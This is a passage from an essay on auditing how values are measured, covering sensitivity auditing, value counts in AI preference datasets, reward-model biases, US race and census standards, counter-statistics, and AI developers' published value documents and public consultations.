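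AI systems can now build multiverses too, but *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. There is no "correct" multiverse to check a list of alternatives against.

Whoever writes the list can also skew the result. An auditor who wanted to defend the hospital could add two more targets, such as the insurer's costs and the hospital's own costs. If these gave Rosa the same ranks as total cost, she would get a place under seven of 24 models, or 29 percent instead of 42, with no change in her case. Leaving out flare-ups would reduce her share to one in six. An auditor with the opposite aim could add absurd options to make the model look unstable. Simson and colleagues included options that they strongly discourage, such as dropping small racial groups from the data, to show the effects.

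Auditors can limit this by publishing the list, with a reason for each option, before training any models, and by letting critics add to it. They should also report results separately for each decision. A result such as "Rosa gets a place under four of the six flare-up models and one of the six cost models" is harder to manipulate than a single percentage, and the hospital can see from it which choice to debate.

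### Sensitivity auditing

Engineers and economists have long used sensitivity analysis to measure how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) argue that sensitivity analysis isn't enough when a model influences policy, because analysts may vary every number in a model built to answer the wrong question. The title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, and they suggest that mathematical models can serve the same purpose.

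Their alternative, sensitivity auditing, also covers the motives behind a model, its hidden assumptions and the interests of the people who use it. The right-hand column applies its seven rules to the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

| Rule | A question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of the model | Do managers use the scores to make decisions or to defend decisions they have already made? |
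| Hunt for assumptions | What has to be true for spending to track illness? |
| Look for suppressed uncertainty | Did anyone play down doubts about the data to make the ranking look firm? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | How does the ranking change with a different target? |
| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders rerun the model on the same data? |
| Do the right sums | Should the hospital rank patients by cost at all? |
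| Focus on the key question and vary all the assumptions together | Who gets a place when the target, inputs and cut-off all change? |

Answering most of these questions takes interviews and argument rather than computing, so a larger model adds little work. Saltelli and colleagues want people outside the profession to take part, including those whom the model affects. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds that not every rule applies to every model.

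An audit can turn up more assumptions than the participants have time to test, so they rank them. They estimate how strongly each assumption affects the result and score how well-founded it is. For example, they may consider how closely a proxy represents the quantity of interest and whether anyone has checked it against independent measurements. They focus most on assumptions with a strong effect and weak support.

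A Dutch government institute calculated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the country, out of about 110. Researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind the figure and reviewed them in a workshop that included the institute's own experts. The assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest support. The top-ranked assumption was that the lines' electromagnetic fields cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to adopt. The audit showed that the figure was an estimate of how many extra cases there would be if the fields do cause leukaemia, but it didn't produce a better estimate.

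The audit of a cost analysis for a large nuclear accident is a clearer example of an audit changing a conclusion. The auditors listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions and showed them to stakeholders, who judged many of the assumptions implausible or contentious. Most stakeholders rejected the model as a relevant tool for policy. That doesn't prove the model was wrong, since people with a stake in a decision may reject an assumption because they dislike the conclusion it supports. An organizer could also get the verdict they wanted by choosing whom to invite.

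Auditors can miss a bad assumption that all the participants share. Saltelli and colleagues describe a safety model for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in which water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers later found traces of atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which implied that the water moved at around three metres a year. Testing every value in the original range would not have revealed this. Participants also need time and expertise. Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2023), in *The Challenge of Quantification*, note that challenging a number with another number takes resources that ordinary citizens don't have.

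### Counting the values in preference data

Another kind of audit takes fewer resources and examines the training data directly. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for human values in Anthropic's preference dataset of more helpful and less harmful answers. They searched nine philosophy, ethics and science-studies journals for papers on "human value" and sorted the values they found into seven categories. Five annotators then assigned 6,501 examples to these categories.

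| Category | Share of examples | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 0.883 |

All five annotators labelled the same 200 examples, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The researchers used the labels to train a small classifier and ran it on the rest of the dataset and on two others. People who checked 500 of its labels judged 84 percent of them correct. Justice and rights were the least common values in every dataset, making up 1.76 percent of Anthropic's and 0.04 percent of one made by OpenAI. Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets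 neglect prosocial and democratic values.

Justice looks rare partly because of how the researchers drew their categories. They put a refusal to help rob a dentist under duty and a refusal to insult Latinos under civility. A single category for treating other people decently, combining duty, civility and justice, would cover 20 percent of the examples. Many people would also say that information seeking is a reason for asking a question, not a value. Without the two information categories, justice makes up almost 10 percent of the rest. All these counts use the same annotations, so the high agreement between annotators is no reason to prefer one over another.

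A bigger problem is that the categories mostly reflect a conversation's topic. One example under civility and tolerance is a request for ways to make society worse for women, with a preferred answer that goes along with the request. In Anthropic's dataset, justice accounted for 1.76 percent of the preferred answers and the same share of the rejected ones. This would be expected if the classifier detects topics, because both answers in a pair reply to the same request.

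The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the frequency of a topic can't reveal what the preferences reward. Split the reward for answer y to request x into a part that depends only on the request and a part that depends on the answer:

r(x, y) = t(x) + v(x, y)

With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) as before, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) = σ(v(x, a) − v(x, b))

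The term t(x) cancels. A count of topics would be the same whether annotators always preferred answers that defend a tenant's rights or always rejected them.

Frequency still matters somewhat, because a model learns little about situations it rarely sees. But 1.76 percent of Anthropic's dataset is about 3,000 pairs, which is enough to teach a model something.

### Measuring what the preferences reward

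An audit of rewards has to compare the preferred answer with the rejected one. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify answers about subjects such as immigration and abortion as supportive, neutral or opposed. In two popular preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed more in style. Training on these datasets usually had little effect on a model's positions, though one method made it 27 percentage points more supportive on climate change. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers with opposite positions, some training methods changed the model's positions considerably.

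Counting is more informative for the earlier round of training, in which a model imitates example answers, if the auditor counts positions rather than topics. About 72 percent of the relevant answers in the WildChat dataset were neutral, and training on it made a small model's answers about immigration 38 points more neutral. But a model's leaning may not match the proportions in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eleven different mixtures of survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data.

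Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the models' full probabilities, which suggests that it doesn't happen simply because a model that has learned a 70–30 split always gives the more probable answer. The pattern mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need a list of values in advance. A program looks for recurring differences between paired answers, and the researchers check which differences predict the annotators' choices. This separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. For instance, if no pair contains one joking and one serious answer, the dataset can't show whether annotators like jokes. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators of Anthropic's dataset disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where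 people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent with no loss of general performance. That is good evidence that the audit found something that affected the trained model.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) also compares datasets by what they reward. All three datasets it examined favoured longer answers, but only two favoured politeness.

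A reward model's preferences can differ from those in its training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a test in which a reward model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

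Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, expanded the test from three questions to 54, using the same ten leading reward models as the earlier study. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In both families, though, words about relationships outnumbered words about achievement among the top ten words.

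The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training, but closing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs. An auditor who examined only the preference data would have missed the gap, because it came from the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues also compared these models directly and found that the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, so an audit of small models could underestimate it.

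Scoring a vocabulary takes far less compute than training a model, but it requires access to the reward model, which companies seldom give outsiders. The scores for one-word answers are also a limited guide to how the reward model would score advice about an eviction.

### Checking the audit's own categories

These audits also depend on choices about measurement. Christian and colleagues used psychologists' word lists, and Bhatia and colleagues reduced every position to support, neutrality or opposition. When a program finds patterns without a list, someone still has to name them and decide which are harmful.

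An audit can rank a model's values very differently depending on the method it uses. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first by asking the models directly and then by observing their choices in invented dilemmas. The correlations between the two rankings were −0.12 and −0.32, which means an auditor can't substitute one method for the other. With only 16 values, correlations of this size could easily be chance, so they don't show that models choose the opposite of what they say they value.

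An auditor can test a category before relying on it. Li and colleagues recommend running the measure on clear and borderline examples that experts have already judged. They also propose rewriting a text to remove the measured quality but keep the subject, then subtracting the new score from the old one. Suppose a classifier gives a "justice" score of 0.90 to an answer that defends a tenant against an illegal eviction. If a neutral description of the same eviction scores 0.85, the classifier is mostly detecting the topic, and only 0.05 of the score comes from defending the tenant.

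## Who has the authority to set and revise what is measured

An auditor who finds that a "justice" classifier mostly detects topics can report the fault, but the company that uses the classifier decides whether to replace it. Likewise, the auditor of the tenants' chatbot could only recommend restoring the deleted exception for illegal requests. Government statisticians have had to settle who may change a measure, because opposing parties rely on the same figures for decades.

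### Professional independence

The United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics are the closest thing to an international rule, though they aren't binding. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the ten principles in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under the principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds (Principle 2) and explain their sources and methods (Principle 3). They are entitled to comment publicly when someone misuses their figures (Principle 4), and they must keep data about individuals confidential (Principle 6).

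The principles protect the choice of how to measure more clearly than the choice of what to measure. Elected politicians often have a say in what is measured. In the United States, the Census Bureau must send Congress the topics of the 2030 census by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026).

Leaving subjects to politicians and methods to statisticians sounds tidy, but contested values also enter through methods, such as the search test for unemployment.

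### Rebuilding the French categories

Diaz-Bone and Didier point out that INSEE, unusually for a statistical institute, employs people both to produce data and to do research with them. That is how Desrosières and his colleague Laurent Thévenot came to study France's socio-professional categories before revising them. Some of the old categories had roots in wage agreements and pension schemes. *Cadres* (managers and senior professionals), for example, had their own pension scheme from 1947.

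The new classification, which came into use in 1982, moved foremen from the manual workers category to "intermediate occupations," a group that also included nurses and primary school teachers. This change alone reduced the official number of manual workers.

Thévenot also studied how people outside the office classify. He and the sociologist Luc Boltanski gave participants cards that each described a person's job and circumstances. The participants sorted the cards into groups, then negotiated a common classification. They tended to build a group around a typical example instead of applying a rule. An AI developer could run the same exercise cheaply before giving annotators a fixed list of labels.

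The French revision is good evidence that people can show that a classification is a convention and still improve it. It is weaker evidence about consent, because the people who sorted the cards were research subjects and had no say in the result. A working group of France's National Council for Statistical Information, which brings together unions, employers, researchers and statisticians, prepared the changes for the 2020 version.

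### How the United States revised its race standards

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the racial and ethnic categories for federal agencies through Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It issued the directive in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce, and revised it in 1997. OMB announced the next revision in June 2022, finished it in March 2024, and described the process in OMB (2024).

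A working group of staff from 35 federal agencies, led by career officials, drafted the proposals. It relied heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau test of different versions of the questions in 1.2 million homes. The bureau then interviewed about 75,000 respondents again to learn how they understood the questions and preferred to identify. The public sent more than 20,000 comments during a 90-day comment period. The group also held 94 listening sessions, and OMB consulted tribal leaders.

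The U.S. Office of Management and Budget combined the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin into one and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. It also explained how it handled objections and requests.

| Objection or request | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| With a single question, many Afro-Latinos would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" | The 2015 test found no significant difference in their numbers, but about half of those in a set of interviews did tick only that box | Combine the questions and do more research |
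| The new category should cover Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese | When the test offered it, 12.6 percent of Armenians, 8.0 percent of Sudanese and no Somalis chose it | Don't list these groups under it, and keep monitoring how they identify |
| The form should identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States | Most comments on the subject agreed, but civil rights groups were among the opponents, and there was little research | Postpone |
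| People should have a box for declining to answer | OMB said that leaving it out maximizes data quality | Refuse |

The working group wanted the instructions to include "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage people of mixed ancestry to tick several boxes. A later test found that this sentence made people considerably less likely to do so, and OMB removed it.

But no amount of testing could determine what the question ought to measure. OMB judged the wording partly by whether answers matched how people prefer to identify. Some commenters replied that an observer's impression of someone's race is a different measure, and may be more useful for studying discrimination. OMB chose self-identification wherever possible, which is a defensible choice about what to measure.

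### The standards in December 2026

The 2024 standards remain in force, but the government has delayed much of their use and is reviewing them. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the standards "continue to be in effect" and gave agencies until March 2026 to submit their plans for adopting them. It also moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029. Mark Calabria, the US chief statistician, said this gave agencies more time "while we review" (Michigan Public, 2025). OMB (2026) then moved the deadline for the plans to March 2027 and left the other deadlines unchanged.

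The American Community Survey was supposed to adopt the new question in 2027. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it would use the 1997 standards for at least another year, according to Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. ACSIncome is built from that survey, so a researcher who builds the 2027 version will get the old categories.

The bureau's September proposal to stop asking about race in the 2030 census goes much further, because the directive can't improve answers that the census doesn't collect. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports the bureau's reasons, which are that a shorter form might encourage more people to respond and that existing government records make some questions less necessary. Other surveys could still ask about race. The bureau hasn't explained how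 it would produce detailed racial counts without people's own answers.

The public had 53 days to comment on the proposed rule, extended from 33. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed. Contreras notes that people with strong feelings are the most likely to write, so the comments don't measure public opinion as a poll would. As of early December, the rule was still a proposal.

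### Privacy methods and small groups

Whoever chooses the privacy methods also affects which categories the public sees. The Census Bureau found in internal tests that linking the 2010 census to commercial data could identify more than 52 million people. For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random errors to published counts.

In a simple version, the office publishes a count plus a random error with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65 and the typical error is about 2.8 people. That error hardly matters for a county with 30,000 Hispanic residents, but it is nearly as large as a count of three Samoans in a village.

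In 2026 the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent, banned added noise and also "swapping", an older technique that exchanges the records of similar households. Opponents of added noise say that it distorts the figures, which is a reasonable complaint about very small areas. Georgetown CCF points out that the 2020 state totals, which determine seats in Congress, contained no added noise.

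Without adding noise to its statistics, the bureau may have to protect small groups by merging them or not publishing them. The 2024 standards require agencies to collect more detailed groups by default, so the bureau may collect detail that it can't publish. A department can therefore remove some categories from the published tables without changing the official list.

### Keeping, refining or abolishing racial categories

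People who want to abolish official racial categories say the government helps create the divisions it counts. Gonzalez (2024), in *Freeing People From the Left Starts With the U.S. Census*, argues that a census category gives a group official approval and changes how its members behave, much as Hacking described. Gonzalez considers the categories arbitrary and wants the president to rescind the directive. In this view, family formation, schooling, values and personal choices explain far more about people's lives than race does. The Census Bureau's "colorblind" argument is narrower because it concerns only the census.

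Those who want to keep the questions say nobody can prove or remedy discrimination without them. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organization, told the bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win voting rights cases. Lin (2026), in *Race-Conscious Data*, argues that suppressing information about race makes it harder for society to redress the harm racism does. Lin also objects to treating this as a quarrel between left and right, and distinguishes six positions, including those of libertarians and "techno-authoritarians".

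Others defend the questions but want better categories. The Leadership Conference's *Comments on Initial Proposals for Updating OMB's Race and Ethnicity Statistical Standards*, from a coalition of civil rights groups, said that the standards need to change as the population changes. Revising the categories also has political effects. An essay published by SSRC, a social science organization, noted that adding a Middle Eastern or North African category could remove several million people from the White total.

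Part of this dispute can be tested. Gonzalez quotes an argument that any division of a population will leave some groups above average and others below, which is true, but chance differences between large groups are tiny. If a million people whose incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000 were randomly split into five equal groups, each group's average would typically be within about $112 of the overall average (50,000/√200,000). A gap of $20,000 needs another explanation. Gonzalez is right that the gap alone doesn't show discrimination caused it, but researchers also need data on race to test whether schooling or family structure did.

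It is harder to test whether official recognition divides a country more than it helps people fight discrimination, and the answer depends partly on what kind of country people want. If the census stopped asking about race, agencies could still classify people by race using other records, and people would have less control over how the government describes them.

### Counter-statistics

People left out of official figures sometimes produce their own. French researchers call this "statactivism". It includes criticizing an official indicator, building a rival one, and counting something the state ignores. Employees may also game a target their managers impose, for example by booking pointless appointments to meet a quota.

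From 2002, French trade unionists and researchers published an index of inequality and poverty called BIP 40. The name reversed PIB, the French abbreviation for GDP, and mocked the CAC 40 share index. The index combined dozens of series on work, income, housing, health and other subjects, and it rose while the official poverty rate was falling. It drew attention to hardship that the official rate missed. But its makers had to decide how much weight to give each series, so a critic could challenge BIP 40 on the same grounds as any other index.

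Desrosières called statistics a "weapon at the service of democracy". *The politics of calculation* (Demortain, 2019) finds that researchers have studied numbers as a means of control and as a means of protest, but have seldom examined how the two relate. How far outsiders change policy by recalculating a problem remains an open question.

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and the Afrozensus are counter-statistics in this sense, and they also illustrate two limits. A voluntary survey may attract people who have had the worst experiences, so it's hard to estimate how common those experiences are. And activists often need official data for comparison. Suppose a tenants' group finds that 300 of 500 evicted households in a city are Black. To tell whether 300 is high, the group needs to know how many Black households and how many other households rent in the city. If the totals are 3,000 and 7,000,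 the eviction rates are 10 percent for Black households and 2.9 percent for the others.

The *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*, kept outside government by dataindex.us, had 375 entries in October 2026 for federal datasets, parts of datasets and tools that the government had ended or removed since January 2025. Volunteers can document these losses, but they can't replace a compulsory national survey.

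### Value documents and public input at AI companies

AI developers have begun to publish the values they train for. Anthropic released a "constitution" for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI released its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. Both companies have since revised these documents, and both have asked members of the public for their views.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and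 80 percent in the other scores 0.72. One with 95 and 30 percent scores about 0.29, even though a majority of all participants would support it if the groups were the same size.

This stops a large group from overruling a small one, but it also removes many of the contested values. Participants were divided on statements about whether AI should prioritize individual liberty or collective welfare. Leaving such statements out doesn't make the model neutral, because its other training data will still tilt its answers toward one side. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles, and it showed less social bias than a comparison model. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

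In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank chatbot answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. It adopted some of the resulting suggestions, postponed others and rejected a few, with reasons. This resembles how OMB handles comments, though OpenAI chose both the participants and the questions.

| | US race standards, 2022–24 | AI developers' value documents |
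|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Federal agencies, tribal leaders and anyone who wished to comment | Mostly experts and samples of people whom the company selects |
| Publication | Proposals, test results, objections and reasons | Principles and some reasons for changes, but rarely the full labelling instructions |
| Appeal | Comments before the decision, then Congress or sometimes the courts | Complaints to the company, which need not respond |
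| Revision | 1977, 1997 and 2024, with a new committee for regular reviews | Whenever the company chooses |

Leaving annotators' instructions and graders' rubrics unpublished matters most for training data, because they determine what happens when the published principles conflict. Publishing only the principles is like saying that the unemployment rate measures joblessness without mentioning that people generally must have looked for work in the past four weeks to be counted.

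Appeals against official statistics are weaker than the table may suggest. Courts can block a decision, as when the US Supreme Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census in 2019 because the government's stated reason wasn't genuine. But someone whom the Census Bureau recodes to another race has no practical way to object. Developers could do better at little expense, for instance by letting tenants' organizations submit examples of bad labels and promising a written answer within 60 days.

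Some statistical procedures would transfer easily. The company with the tenants' chatbot could test two drafts of its instructions on a few hundred pairs of answers, then ask the annotators what they thought "helpful" meant. When it changes the instructions, it could have people label 1,000 pairs under both versions. If the preferred answer changes in 120 pairs, later users will know that a new model may behave differently because of the instructions rather than because it is more capable. The company could also publish the proposals it rejected and set a date for the next review.

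AI companies shouldn't revise their labels as slowly as statistical offices revise official measures. Statistical offices have good reason to keep long data series comparable, but a company that discovers its labels reward help with illegal evictions should fix them that week. Public comment is also harder to organize for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries, and no single public has an obvious claim to decide.

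### Who gave developers the authority?

Critics object that even a perfect consultation would leave the decision with a private company. Nobody elected its managers, and they choose whom to ask and whether to listen. Unlike people counted in a census, users can switch to another chatbot, but switching doesn't help a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to draft her eviction notice.

Defenders of the companies can reply that a public mandate doesn't keep politics out of measurement. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August 2026. In Greece, prosecutors spent years pursuing Andreas Georgiou, the former head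 of the national statistical office, over deficit figures that the EU's own statisticians had accepted. Giving governments control of AI values could bring the same pressure to chatbots. A 2025 executive order already requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality.

The reply is a good argument against letting a ministry decide what to measure, but it doesn't give developers the authority to decide. Public procedures also make interference easier to detect. Reporters could compare the old integrity policy with the new one, and anyone can read the proposed census rule and the comments on it. Outsiders will probably never know if a manager at an AI company deletes a line from the labelling instructions.

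A developer could narrow that difference by publishing its instructions and giving an outside panel the power to order a new test of a disputed label. The developer would also have to give up the ability to dismiss the panel's members or cut its budget. Otherwise, it could drop the arrangement as easily as the Commerce Department dropped its ban.
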